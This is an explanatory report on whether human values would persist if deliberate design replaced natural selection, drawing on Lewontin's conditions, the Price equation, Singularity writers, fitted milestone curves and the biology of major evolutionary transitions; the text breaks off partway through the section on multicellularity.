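# Would human values survive a transition beyond Darwinian evolution?

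## What is being asked, and how evolution is defined

Natural selection is the process by which the traits of living things that leave more offspring become more common in later generations. It played a large part in shaping every intelligent species that biologists know of, including humans. Some writers expect deliberate change to replace natural selection as the main force acting on intelligent life, as people, or machines that people build, alter minds and bodies by editing genes, writing software and redesigning institutions. Several of them expect this to happen at the Singularity, a hypothetical period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too deep for present humans to foresee or steer.

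In this report, human values are the things people care about for their own sake, together with the dispositions that make them care. A woman who wants money to buy a house for her children values the children for their own sake and the money only as a means. The definition includes dispositions because a principle can survive in writing after everyone who cared about it has died. Humans have never agreed on a single list of values, but the question doesn't require one. Whether human values would survive is also a separate question from whether they deserve to.

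"Natural selection stops" can mean at least three things, and telling them apart requires a definition. Some readers may suppose that human values would be safer once selection stopped, and others that values would be lost without the process that helped to produce them, but both groups would be assuming that the phrase has one clear meaning.

### The conditions for natural selection

The definition of evolution that biologists and philosophers cite most often comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), which reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ, different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring correlate in how much they contribute to future generations. Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while these principles hold. They are usually shortened to variation,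 differential reproduction and heredity.

Lewontin's 1970 version of the heredity condition requires fitness itself, meaning success in leaving offspring, to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, explained why that is too strict. If height is heritable and tall people have more children than short people in one generation, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on family size from then on. So it is enough for the trait to be heritable, which is all that Lewontin's versions from the 1980s require.

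Genes are not on the list. Lewontin himself pointed out that offspring could resemble their parents because of Mendelian genes, material in the cell outside the nucleus, or culture. A custom that children learn from their parents can therefore evolve by natural selection, as long as people who keep it leave more children than people who do not. Scarcity is not on the list either. A population of two bacterial strains with more broth than it can use will still evolve if one strain divides faster.

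The conditions also don't require evolution to be blind, which matters more for the present question. Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that the conditions don't specify where new variants come from or why some leave more copies than others. They still hold if an engineer designs every variant and a committee decides which ones to reproduce. Darwin himself began *On the Origin of Species* with what he called methodical selection, in which farmers and fanciers breed animals and plants for a purpose, and then moved on to natural selection, which has no selector.

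Godfrey-Smith notes that a few authors add a fourth requirement, that new variation be random. One of them is Lewontin himself, in a 1999 paper with Joseph Fracchia on whether culture evolves. Godfrey-Smith rejects this requirement, arguing that selection can act on variation that already leans in a useful direction, although it may then explain less of the outcome than it does when variation is random. A process can therefore satisfy the definition even when selection explains very little of the outcome.

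In the broader usage, Darwinian selection is change in a population that occurs because heritable variants leave different numbers of copies. In directed change, an agent chooses the new variant for a purpose, by editing, design, teaching or breeding. The two overlap in dog breeding, where the breeder pursues a purpose by making some dogs leave more puppies than others.

### What "beyond Darwinian evolution" can mean

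People who expect intelligent life to leave Darwinian evolution behind often expect new variants to be designed instead of arising from copying errors. Something similar happened long ago, when natural selection built human brains. According to the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, brains can do better than try out new behaviours to see which ones work. They can reason and plan, and improve an idea without testing it in the world at every step. This avoids an enormous number of failures, but selection still occurs if some designed variants spread faster than others and pass on their differences.

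Others take "beyond Darwinian evolution" to mean change that is faster than genetic change. Genetic change in humans takes many generations of some decades each, while a fashion or a piece of software can spread in a week. But Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the amount of selection depends on the number of generations rather than the number of years, and that AI systems might one day go through several generations in a few minutes. If he is right, faster change means more selection each year.

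One type of organism can outcompete another just by reproducing faster. Godfrey-Smith describes two types that reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves exactly two offspring, so the types are equally fit if fitness is simply the number of offspring. Yet the quick type doubles every day while the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.4 per day. If they start in equal numbers, the quick type outnumbers the slow by 32 to 1 after ten days.

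The remaining possibility is that someone chooses the criterion of success. Boudry and Friederich distinguish directing variation from guiding selection, and judge guiding selection to be more consequential. They give the example of dogs, many of which breeders have selected for meekness and obedience, killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding. Lewontin's conditions hold under breeding as they do in the wild, but different traits are associated with leaving many descendants.

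Only choosing the criterion for selection changes which traits it favors. Design changes the variants available for selection, and speed changes how often selection happens. In a future full of designed minds that change by the hour, whatever copies itself best could still take over. A slow world with random mutations could move in a direction that somebody wanted, if somebody controlled who reproduced. Whether a process is Darwinian is often a matter of degree, but for the fate of values the label matters less than who or what sets the criterion.

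### Selection and transmission in one equation

Lewontin's conditions do not determine how much a population will change, or guarantee that it will change at all. Godfrey-Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, which goes roughly as follows. Twelve people are divided equally among three levels of wealth. Of the four richest, two have two children each, who stay at the top, and two have one child each, who drops a level. The four in the middle have one child each, and half of these children drop a level. At the bottom, two people have one child each and two have none. All three conditions hold, because wealth varies, wealth runs in families, and richer people have more children. Yet the next generation again has four people at each level. The higher birth rate among the rich raises average wealth, and the children who drop a level lower it by the same amount.

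George Price published an equation in 1970 that separates the two pushes. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is each population member's score on some trait, z̄ is the average score, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A member's fitness, w, is the number of descendants it leaves, and w̄ is average fitness. Cov(w, z), the covariance of fitness and score, is positive if high scorers tend to leave more descendants, negative if they tend to leave fewer, and zero if there is no overall tendency. Δz is the difference between a member's score and the average score of its descendants. E is the average over the whole population, and the w inside the bracket gives more weight to members with more descendants.

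To derive the equation, let q be the share of the old generation that a given type makes up, and q′ the share of the new generation that descends from it, so that q′ = qw/w̄. Let z′ be the average score of those descendants. The average score then changes from the sum of qz to the sum of q′z′. Adding and subtracting the sum of q′z splits this change, without approximation, into two parts. The selection term, Cov(w, z)/w̄, is the sum of (q′ − q)z, in which shares change while scores stay fixed. The transmission term, E(wΔz)/w̄, is the sum of q′(z′ − z), in which scores change at the new shares.

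Frank classifies descendants by their ancestors' traits, whatever the descendants themselves are like. If parents who score 0 edit their child to score 1, the child counts as a descendant of people who scored 0, and the difference goes into Δz. The transmission term therefore includes deliberate editing, along with teaching, mutation, miscopying and any outside event that alters the offspring (Frank mentions lightning).

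*The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates the split between selection and transmission with a grocer's three apples, of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. A shopper takes the best one. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, and the whole gain of 0.4 is due to selection. If the shopper handles every apple roughly while choosing, and each loses 0.05, the average in the basket is 0.85. The selection term is still +0.4, and the transmission term is −0.05. The shopper's taste is a chosen criterion, and it affects average quality only through selection.

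Whether a change counts as selection or transmission depends on what we count. Suppose a couple makes several embryos and implants the one with a certain gene. If we count embryos, this is selection, because some embryos leave descendants and others don't. If we count couples, it is transmission, because the couple has one child either way, but the child differs from the one chance would have given them.

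Suppose half a population scores 1 on a trait that people value, such as generosity to strangers, and half scores 0. Those who score 1 have a fitness of 1 and those who score 0 have a fitness of 1.2, perhaps because generous people give something up. Average fitness is 1.1 and the covariance between fitness and score is −0.05, so selection changes the mean score by −0.05/1.1, or about −0.045. If children have the same scores as their parents, the mean drops from 0.5 to about 0.455. If every parent instead raises the child's score by 0.05, through editing or upbringing, the transmission term is +0.05 and the total change is about +0.005, so the mean rises slightly to about 0.505.

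The selection term is as large in the second case as in the first, but the parents have outweighed it, and they will have to do so again in every later generation. If nobody intervenes and the two lineages keep their fitness, the mean falls to about 0.14 after ten generations. If every generation adds 0.05, the mean reaches about 0.64. Either way, the lineages that began with the value make up only 14 per cent of the population. The higher average therefore depends on continuing to instil generosity in the descendants of everybody else.

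Direction can eliminate selection, not just outweigh it, if parents set every child's score to 1. The scores then don't vary, so Lewontin's condition of variation fails and the selection term is zero. If even one family leaves its children at 0, the variation returns, along with the 20 per cent advantage.

Some mathematical biologists regard the equation as empty. Frank quotes critics who call it a tautology and compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that the secret of success is to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is a tautology in a sense, since it restates total change in another form, and that it cannot follow a population over many rounds without further assumptions. The ten-generation figures above, for example, assume that fitness stays with the lineage. The equation can still separate the change due to selection from the change due to transmission,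 which is what the question about values requires. Anyone who claims that "design will replace selection" therefore has to show that the transmission term will exceed the selection term in every generation in which the two act in opposite directions.

Two other limits of the Price equation matter more when the trait is a value. First, its terms are statistical, so they don't establish causes. *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* gives the standard warning that a covariance between a trait and fitness may come from a common cause. If people who prize independence have fewer children, independence may be the reason, or long schooling may lead people both to prize independence and to have fewer children. Second, values are often kinds rather than amounts. Religions, for example, can't be averaged. Mann extends the equation to such cases by tracking the share of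 each kind in the population, which suits values better than a mean does.

The equation does not settle which term is larger, as *Price's equation made clear* states explicitly. For culture, there is some reason to expect the transmission term to be larger. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, argues that the features of cultural traditions that look designed may owe more to transmission biases (the regular ways people alter what they learn from others) than to selection among traditions. This claim is about culture so far, in which most people have learned from other people, and it may not hold for minds that can copy themselves exactly.

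### Persistence, drift and displacement

Values persist when later generations, or whatever minds succeed them, still hold them and act on them, even if much else has changed. For example, parents might teach their children to keep promises, and the grandchildren might still keep theirs while living in another country and speaking another language.

Value drift is change in values that accumulates across generations, copies or revisions without anyone having chosen the result. For example, a parish might found a choir for worship. Each new conductor picks slightly more ambitious music, each new member joins for slightly different reasons, and after sixty years the choir exists to give concerts, though nobody decided that it should. Biologists use "drift" more narrowly, for changes in a population that come from chance rather than selection. Value drift can also come from unintended selection,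 or from a small bias in how children understand their parents.

Displacement is the loss of influence by those who hold human values to agents or institutions that lack them, and it can happen without anyone changing their mind. A town's bakers may care as much about good bread as they did ten years ago, yet have little say in what the town eats because a supermarket chain focused on its margins has taken over the trade. A survey of opinion would miss this change, and so would the Price equation if one counted heads. But a share of the population need not be a share of heads. Price himself, in an example Mann retells, weights flasks of solution by volume. If one weighted by wealth or decision-making power instead, the bakers' share would fall.

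Deliberate revision of values is neither drift nor persistence. Suppose parents decide after long thought that their children should care less about status, and they make that happen. Whether anything has been lost is a philosophical question that can't be settled by measurement.

Several very different kinds of evidence bear on these questions. Writers on the Singularity have described the transition, and the biological record includes earlier transitions in which independent organisms became parts of larger ones. Theorists have argued over whether competition must displace values or control could hold them steady, and philosophers have argued over which changes would be losses. Demographers and geneticists can measure the selection and transmission of genes and opinions in living people, but only over short periods. Experimenters have selected molecules, animals and software by criteria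 of their own. Companies are now building and copying AI systems, which provides a case in progress. Nobody has observed the transition itself, so each kind of evidence is relevant only to the extent that its circumstances resemble a world in which minds can be designed.

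## The Singularity described as a step in evolution

Writers have expected something to take over from natural selection for almost as long as the theory has existed. Most place this transition in a sequence with earlier steps, such as the origin of life or the arrival of humans, and several use that sequence to predict what will happen next. They disagree about what will direct change afterwards and whether what people now care about will survive.

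### What takes over from natural selection

Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand and later a novelist, applied Darwin's theory to machinery four years after *On the Origin of Species* appeared. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press* in June 1863, he traced machines from the lever to the steamship *Great Eastern* and concluded that they had developed far faster than animals or plants. He wrote that, among machines, usefulness to people had taken the place of natural selection. People therefore set the criterion, as a dog breeder does. But Butler thought they would lose control by applying it, because more powerful and self-regulating machines are more useful, and people would keep building them until they themselves became the inferior race.

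This is displacement, since nobody in the story gives up any values. Humans become to the machines what horses and dogs are to humans, probably better off than before but with no say in what happens. Butler also described the machines as morally superior, free of avarice, jealousy and guilt, though he said they would want nothing at all. He expected them to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their young. This is weak reassurance, because he also thought people might one day want machines to reproduce by themselves and bring that about. The letter is satirical and ends with a call to destroy every machine. Butler later developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon*.

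Almost a century later, in *New Bottles for New Wine* (1957), the biologist Julian Huxley wrote that man had become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution", a post humanity had not asked for and could not refuse. In his view, people were already determining the direction of evolution on Earth, whether they knew it or not. Ćirković (2008) writes in *Against the Empire* that Huxley was clear that natural selection would play no part in the next stage. The geneticist Walter Bodmer, reviewing a later collection of Huxley's essays in *Human Evolution at the Crossroads*, identified its central theme as "psychosocial evolution", Huxley's term for change through culture and conscious purpose.

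Huxley was confident about values. He proposed the word transhumanism for the new outlook, and Huxley explained it as "man remaining man, but transcending himself" by realising new possibilities of human nature. Continuity is part of that definition, so it can't also serve as evidence that values would continue. A managing director also needs a policy. Huxley supported eugenics before and after the Second World War, so one of his policies was to influence who had children, which changes the criterion of selection without ending selection. (The philosopher David Pearce has since proposed leaving the direction to parents, who would choose their children's genes.)

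In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection can work, because "the world acts as its own simulator". A variant has to live or die before anyone can tell whether it is any good. Humans can run the trial in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines that ran such trials faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. They could also design minds, so each generation might produce a more intelligent one in less time than the last. Vinge credited the idea of this runaway to I. J. Good, who had written in the 1960s of an "intelligence explosion". He thought it might begin with computers, with networks and their users, with close links between people and machines, or with biological improvements to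 the brain, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Simulation changes how minds try out variants, but Vinge thought competition would determine what they look for. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which forbids it merely lets someone else get it first. He also thought that rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, so people competing with each other would favour the dangerous version. Engineers would choose every design for a purpose, but competition that nobody had chosen would decide which designs succeeded.

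Vinge thought human extinction possible. He also imagined a world where minds of roughly human ability served as components, some with a single-minded dedication that would put a person in a mental hospital today. In the best case, humans would become their own successors, but even then he doubted that values could carry over unchanged. He said a mind that lives for thousands of years must either grow or repeat itself, and he asked what fellow-feeling a vastly larger mind could have with the one it started as. He also argued that our ideas of good and evil assume separate, fairly fixed minds connected by slow channels such as speech, and would not fit minds able to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought some ethics would still apply and that much of what people value need never be lost, though his examples were knowledge, memory and thought and did not include love or fairness.

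Successors derived from humans would not necessarily be kinder. Vinge pointed out that people carry millions of years of evolutionary baggage that makes them treat competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be more benign. Anyone who wants human values to survive therefore has to consider that most people would be glad to lose some of the dispositions behind those values.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil places the Singularity in a history of the universe, which he divides into six epochs according to where information resides: in physics and chemistry, in DNA, in brains, in technology, in a merger of technology with human intelligence, and in a universe saturated with intelligence. Each epoch uses what the previous one produced. After the merger, intelligence redesigns itself. Kurzweil expects the result to contain more beauty, creativity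 and love, and he counts it as human because it grows out of humanity and continues the human habit of exceeding limits. This test is so generous that a civilisation whose members felt no affection for one another could pass it by continually extending its powers.

The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Dick (2003) quotes at length in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, is similarly generous. He foresaw a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and thought we could take pride in machines that called themselves our descendants. But such machines could succeed us without caring about anything we care about.

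Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, asked what kind of minds a search for extraterrestrial intelligence would be likely to find. He calculated that the first intelligent life could have appeared about 7.5 billion years ago. On Earth, cultural evolution is overtaking natural selection after only a few thousand years of civilisation. Dick concluded that a civilisation that survives more than 1,000 years into its computer age will almost certainly be postbiological. If the biological phase lasts thousands of years and the postbiological phase lasts billions, only about one technological civilisation in a million is biological at any given time.

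Dick used what he called the Intelligence Principle to argue from great age to machine minds. It holds that the main driver of cultural evolution is the effort to preserve, increase and pass on knowledge and mental ability, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". His reasoning is partly Darwinian: knowledge has survival value, so a society that passes up a chance to increase its intelligence risks losing to competitors. Minds with goals direct the change, but competition penalises those that pursue goals other than increasing intelligence.

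Dick conceded that no theory of cultural evolution is widely accepted and that he was extrapolating from current trends. He also considered an objection from Francis Fukuyama, who wanted governments to regulate biotechnology to protect human nature. Dick replied that such objections may lose their force in the long term as the Intelligence Principle takes effect, but this reply assumes the principle that the objection calls into question. Even if the principle is true, it predicts only how much intelligence there will be, not what the intelligence will be for. Dick agreed that postbiological minds would be capable of great good or great evil, and that how they used their abilities would remain "a value question no less than for humans".

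The astronomer Milan Ćirković took the argument further, reasoning that if natural selection gave people their drives to have children, protect relatives and settle new territory, those drives should become largely irrelevant once minds stop being biological. He accused transhumanists of imagining "new means toward old ends". In a society of uploads (minds that run on computers as copies of particular brains), he saw no genes to pass on, no kin selection and no struggle over ecological niches. He therefore expected advanced civilisations to resemble compact city-states that perfect their use of resources, rather than empires that spread across the galaxy. If he is right, much of what people care about for its own sake is at risk, because love of one's children belongs to the same set of drives.

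His conclusion doesn't follow as easily as he suggests, though. A motive can outlast the process that produced it. An upload of a devoted mother would start out with her devotion, whether or not it still served a biological end. Selection also doesn't need biology. Ćirković himself expects copies of minds to be easy to make. If some uploads choose to copy themselves more often than others, and their copies share that inclination, Lewontin's conditions hold and the urge to multiply will spread.

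Ćirković and Robert Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, suggested that this phase might be the seventh "megatrajectory" of life, a term the palaeontologists Andrew Knoll and Richard Bambach had introduced for the broadest stages in life's history. Ćirković later doubted that it would be the last. In *Post-postbiological evolution?*, Ćirković (2018) argued that in many scenarios technology will reintegrate with the natural universe, until nobody can distinguish the products of culture from the environment. Human values might survive this if someone still managed the technology for people's benefit, but they might be lost if selection again acted on it with nobody directing the process.

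### Fitting a curve to the milestones

Some of these writers think the great steps have come at intervals that shrink in a regular way, so one can calculate when the pattern must break down.

Kurzweil published several charts of this kind. One used a list by Theodore Modis, who worked in Geneva and picked out 27 milestones, from the origin of the Milky Way 10 billion years ago to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. In Moscow, the physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life 4 billion years ago to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared Modis's and Panov's bibliographies and found no source in common.

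Korotayev divided one by the number of years from each event to the next, which gives a rate in events per year. He then fitted the rates with a hyperbola:

y = C/(t* − t)

Here y is the rate at date t, C is a constant, and t* is the date at which the rate would become infinite. The best fit for Modis's list was y = 2.054/(2029 − t). For Panov's list, C was about 1.9 and t* was 2027. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve never becomes infinite. On a hyperbola, when the rate doubles, the speed at which it rises quadruples.

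The intervals shrink because each wait is a fixed fraction of the time left. If we round C to 2, the rate in 1829, 200 years before the singularity, is 2/200, or one event per century. The next event is due in 1929, when 100 years remain and the wait has fallen to 50 years. Further events follow in 1979, 2004 and around 2016. Each wait takes up half of the remaining time, so the formula gives infinitely many events before 2029.

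The same formula with C = 2.054 comes fairly close to the waits in Modis's list over a huge range of time:

| Milestone on Modis's list | Years before 2000 | Wait until his next milestone | Wait on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| First complex cells | 2 billion | 1 billion years | 970 million years |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million years | 102 million years |
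| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million years | 1.1 million years |
| Differentiation of human DNA types | 200,000 | 94,300 years | 97,400 years |
| Greek city-states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 years | 1,200 years |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 years | 124 years |

On this curve, the wait for an event that is supposed to rank with agriculture or the printing press falls to about eighteen months by 2026.

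Korotayev reports that the curves account for 99.9 per cent of the variation in each list. But he admits he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov selected, described and dated their events. He began to take the lists seriously when he found that two people working independently had produced almost the same equation.

A shared habit in how people choose events could have the same effect. If a chronicler picks one memorable event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, and so on by powers of ten down to ten years ago, the wait after each event is nine-tenths of the time between that event and the present. The rate of events is then about 1.11 divided by the number of years before the present. That is a hyperbola with its singularity on the day of writing, whatever the events were. Modis's list has nearly three events for each power of ten, and Panov's has a little over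 two. People tend to divide history this way because they know and care more about recent events.

Modis's list has other signs of this habit. One milestone, dated to 430 million years ago, covers the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the first trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which appeared over about 200 million years. The car and the transistor fall under separate milestones 50 years apart. Korotayev also found that the two lists agreed on both the name and the date of just one milestone, and barely corresponded between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. He rightly takes this as evidence that the lists are independent, but we should also expect it if almost any list with this spacing produces the curve.

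The date of the singularity is less certain than the figures 2027 and 2029 suggest. In *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations*, Panov estimates 2004, plus or minus 15 years. Korotayev cites work by Sergey Grinchenko, published in 2001, that puts it at 1981. All these dates are within a few decades of when they were calculated, as they would be if the power-of-ten habit were responsible.

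### The population curve

World population gives better evidence because it doesn't require anyone to choose milestones. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot reported in *Science* that a hyperbola fitted estimates of population from the year 1 to 1958. The curve became infinite at 2026.87, which gave the paper its title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Korotayev uses a rounded version in which the population in year t, in millions, is 215,000/(2027 − t). For 1970 that gives 3.77 billion, close to the actual figure of about 3.7 billion.

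There is also a plausible mechanism, in which more people make more inventions and better technology supports more people. This feedback makes the percentage growth rate rise with the size of the population, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant. The formula implies growth of about 1.75 per cent a year in 1970 and 20 per cent a year at the start of 2022.

Growth slowed instead, as people in one country after another had fewer children. The population began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s, half a century before it was supposed to reach infinity, and the gap kept widening. The formula gives 215 billion people for the start of 2026. The world has a little over 8 billion, and the number is growing by less than 1 per cent a year.

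Korotayev reads the dates from the milestone lists in the same way. He thinks a singularity in such an equation shows that one trend must end and give way to another. He sees no reason to expect technology to accelerate by many orders of magnitude around 2029, and thinks the date more likely marks an inflection point, after which change slows over the long term. He believes the slowdown has already begun, and dates the turn in population and economic growth to about 1973. Panov agrees that the old law cannot continue past the singularity, which he describes as a concentration of evolutionary crises.

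The history of population growth supports Korotayev's general point that hyperbolic growth can end quietly, but it is weaker evidence that technological progress will slow. The studies he cites for a technological slowdown date from 2018 or earlier, before the rapid advances in AI that followed. The population feedback also broke when greater wealth stopped leading to more children. If machines could do the inventing, as Vinge expected, the feedback could resume without any more people.

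Even if milestones were arriving faster, that would not show whether things were getting better. Modis's list of milestones includes the extinction of the dinosaurs and the Second World War.

### From past progress to good values

Many people nevertheless find evolution's long record encouraging. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) calls this the Panglossian view, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who thinks everything is for the best. On this view, evolution of one kind or another has led from simple replicators to minds, knowledge and longer lives, which gives us good reason to think it will continue in desirable directions.

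The argument works only if the past trend is more than an accident. Robert Wright argues in *Nonzero* that it is. He says that in both nature and human history, those who find ways to share the gains from cooperation tend to do better than those who don't, so larger and more complex forms of cooperation keep appearing. Stephen Jay Gould, in contrast, argued in *Wonderful Life* that the history of life depended on accidents, and that if it started again from the same point, it would probably not produce anything like humans. Even if Wright is correct, a trend towards complexity isn't a trend towards what people value. Armies and slave plantations also depend on complex cooperation, and when single cells joined to form bodies, the added complexity didn't have to benefit each cell.

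The Russian scholar Akop Nazaretyan proposed a more direct connection between power and good conduct, which he called the Law of Techno-Humanitarian Balance. Panov explains it with the example of early humans, who had no claws or fangs. Once they had stone tools, they could easily kill one another, and especially aggressive populations may have left no descendants. The survivors acquired a restraint on killing, at first through their genes and later through custom. As weapons improved, the restraints had to strengthen. Nazaretyan claimed that they did so fast enough for bloodshed per person to fall even as weapons became deadlier.

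Panov applies this to the Singularity, arguing that a civilisation that comes through it must have found ways to deter aggression, limit consumption and overcome the self-interest of states and companies, because otherwise it would have destroyed itself or declined. He already sees such restraint in the sterilisation of spacecraft bound for Mars and in the decision to burn up the Galileo probe in Jupiter's atmosphere in 2003 so that it could not contaminate the moon Europa. He claims only that civilisations will be restrained if they survive. Nobody knows whether ours is becoming restrained quickly enough.

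That condition makes the hypothesis much less reassuring, because it describes only the civilisations that survive and doesn't tell us whether ours will be one of them. In the past, selection could act on many separate groups, so if one was ruined, others carried on. If a planetary civilisation fails, no other, more restrained society will be there to replace it. Restraint is also only a small part of what people value. Panov counts laws and punishment as "humanisation" if they keep technology from destroying the civilisation, so a police state that kept the peace for a million years would qualify.

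One of Bostrom's two objections to the Panglossian view is that past progress may have been luck. Even 4 billion years of progress doesn't rule this out. Bostrom points to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain situations contain anyone to observe them. Suppose that on 99.9 per cent of planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its origins. The people on the remaining 0.1 per cent would look back on an unbroken run of success, just as we do. Observers would see the same thing if life nearly always led to intelligence, so we can't tell from our record alone which hypothesis is true.

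Some philosophers would dispute the last step because they think our existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers, and so favours the hypothesis that intelligence is common. The selection effect also applies to only part of the record. We could not exist if life had died out a billion years ago, but there would still be people to observe the world if slavery had not been abolished and child mortality had not fallen, as there were in 1700. The progress of the last few centuries is therefore some evidence about what human societies tend to do, though it comes from a very short period. The selection effect is a bigger problem for Nazaretyan's hypothesis, because if a society's weapons had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it as a counterexample.

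Bostrom's other objection applies even if the rise of intelligence was close to inevitable. A trend can hold for billions of years and then change when conditions do. He is less interested in the obvious danger of a sudden catastrophe than in a future where complexity and intelligence keep increasing while everything we value gradually disappears. He describes how competition among uploads could lead to this. He argues that we have no strong reason either to expect or to rule out the conditions that would bring it about, and he recommends agnosticism in place of the Panglossian view.

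## What past major transitions did to the parts they absorbed

Several times, organisms that once reproduced on their own have become parts of something larger. The mitochondria that supply energy in human cells descend from free-living bacteria, and the cells themselves descend from single-celled organisms. People might become parts in a similar way if they join with designed minds or with institutions that run on them. What happened to the earlier parts is some of the only direct evidence of what might then happen to people.

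### The theory of major transitions

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They mainly looked for changes in how living things store and pass on information. As *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* notes, they also observed that units that could replicate independently before a transition could replicate only as parts of a larger unit after it. Their original list had eight entries, which *Early evolution without a tree of life* sets out. Szathmáry shortened it to seven in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015).

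| 1995 list | 2015 list |
|---|---|
| Replicating molecules in compartments | Protocells, including chromosomes |
| Chromosomes | (part of protocells) |
| DNA and proteins | The genetic code, and cells like those of bacteria |
| Eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus | Eukaryotic cells, including sex |
| Sexual populations | (part of eukaryotic cells) |
| (no entry) | Plastids, which carry out photosynthesis in plant cells |
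| Multicellular life | Multicellular life |
| Colonies | Eusocial animal societies, such as beehives |
| Human societies | Human societies with language |

Szathmáry accepts that the list combines changes in inheritance with changes in individuality. Early systems of inheritance could pass on only a few types. DNA and language allow far more combinations than there have ever been organisms, so there is no practical limit on the variants available to evolution.

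A change in individuality creates a new unit of selection. Bodies meet Lewontin's conditions, as do the cells inside them. Szathmáry borrows three stages from the philosopher Samir Okasha. At first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Then the group begins to count as a unit, though its success still rises and falls with that average. In the last stage, the group's success no longer depends on the average in this way. An oak, for example, can leave thousands of acorns even though nearly all of its cells die with the tree.

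Critics object that no single principle unites the list of major transitions, and that human societies do not meet the criterion of absorbing once-independent units into a higher-level individual. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) warn against calling a change a major transition just because it seems important to us, a problem that also affected Modis's milestones. The cases of absorption are better supported because biologists can check what happened to the parts' reproduction.

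The biologist David Queller divided these cases by whether the partners were relatives or unlike. In a fraternal transition, relatives stay together, gain from their greater size and later divide up the work. Multicellular bodies began this way. In an egalitarian transition, unlike partners combine different abilities, as they did in the first eukaryotic cells. Both partners have to go on reproducing because neither can produce the other, but despite the name, they needn't have equal control.

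### How a bacterium became a mitochondrion

The eukaryotic cell began as two organisms, a bacterium and an archaeon. Archaea look like bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. Biologists dispute how the bacterium got inside. Some think the host could already engulf prey and failed to digest one. Others think engulfing came later because only mitochondria could have supplied enough energy for it to evolve. Szathmáry doubts the energy argument but admits that the picture is less clear than it was in 1995.

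Inside the host cell, the bacterium's descendants provided more energy per gene, so the cell could maintain many more genes. They also lost most of their own genome. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes them as subordinate to the nucleus, which came from the archaeal host. The host changed too. Stretches of bacterial DNA called introns presumably spread through its genome and broke up the compact arrangement of its genes.

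Mitochondria still multiply, but only inside cells, and in most species they reach the next generation through one parent. Inheritance through one parent suppresses conflict between mitochondria and their hosts by limiting the spread of selfish variants. Suppose 1 per cent of a population carries a variant that copies itself quickly, supplies little energy and takes over any cell it shares with the normal kind. If both parents passed on mitochondria and people mated at random, every child with at least one carrier parent would become a carrier, and the share of carriers in the next generation would be 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. While the variant was rare, that share would nearly double every generation, so the variant could spread even if it killed almost half of the children who carried it.

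If only mothers pass on mitochondria, the variant's share stays at 1 per cent before any deaths, so any harm it does will make it rarer. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, counts inheritance from one parent as the resolution of this conflict between organelles and the nucleus. The resolution is imperfect, because mitochondria in a male leave no descendants where only mothers transmit them. Selection on mitochondria therefore does nothing to favour variants that are good for males.

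### How cells became parts of a body

Multicellular life arose more than 20 times, though only plants, animals and fungi developed its more spectacular forms. In lineages that can no longer live as single cells, it began when cells stayed attached after dividing. A larger clump may have fed or dispersed better. Later the cells specialised, and in animals most became soma, the body's working tissue, while a separate germ line produced the eggs and sperm.

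Natural selection can favour a cell that leaves no offspring if it helps relatives to leave more. Bourke gives the condition, known as Hamilton's rule, as:

b × r(sib) > c × r(off)

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number of extra siblings its help produces. The two r terms are the helper's relatedness to siblings and to offspring. Cells in a young clump are clones, so both r terms equal 1 and the rule reduces to b > c. A cell that gives up ten descendants so its neighbours can produce eleven more still increases the number of copies of its genes.

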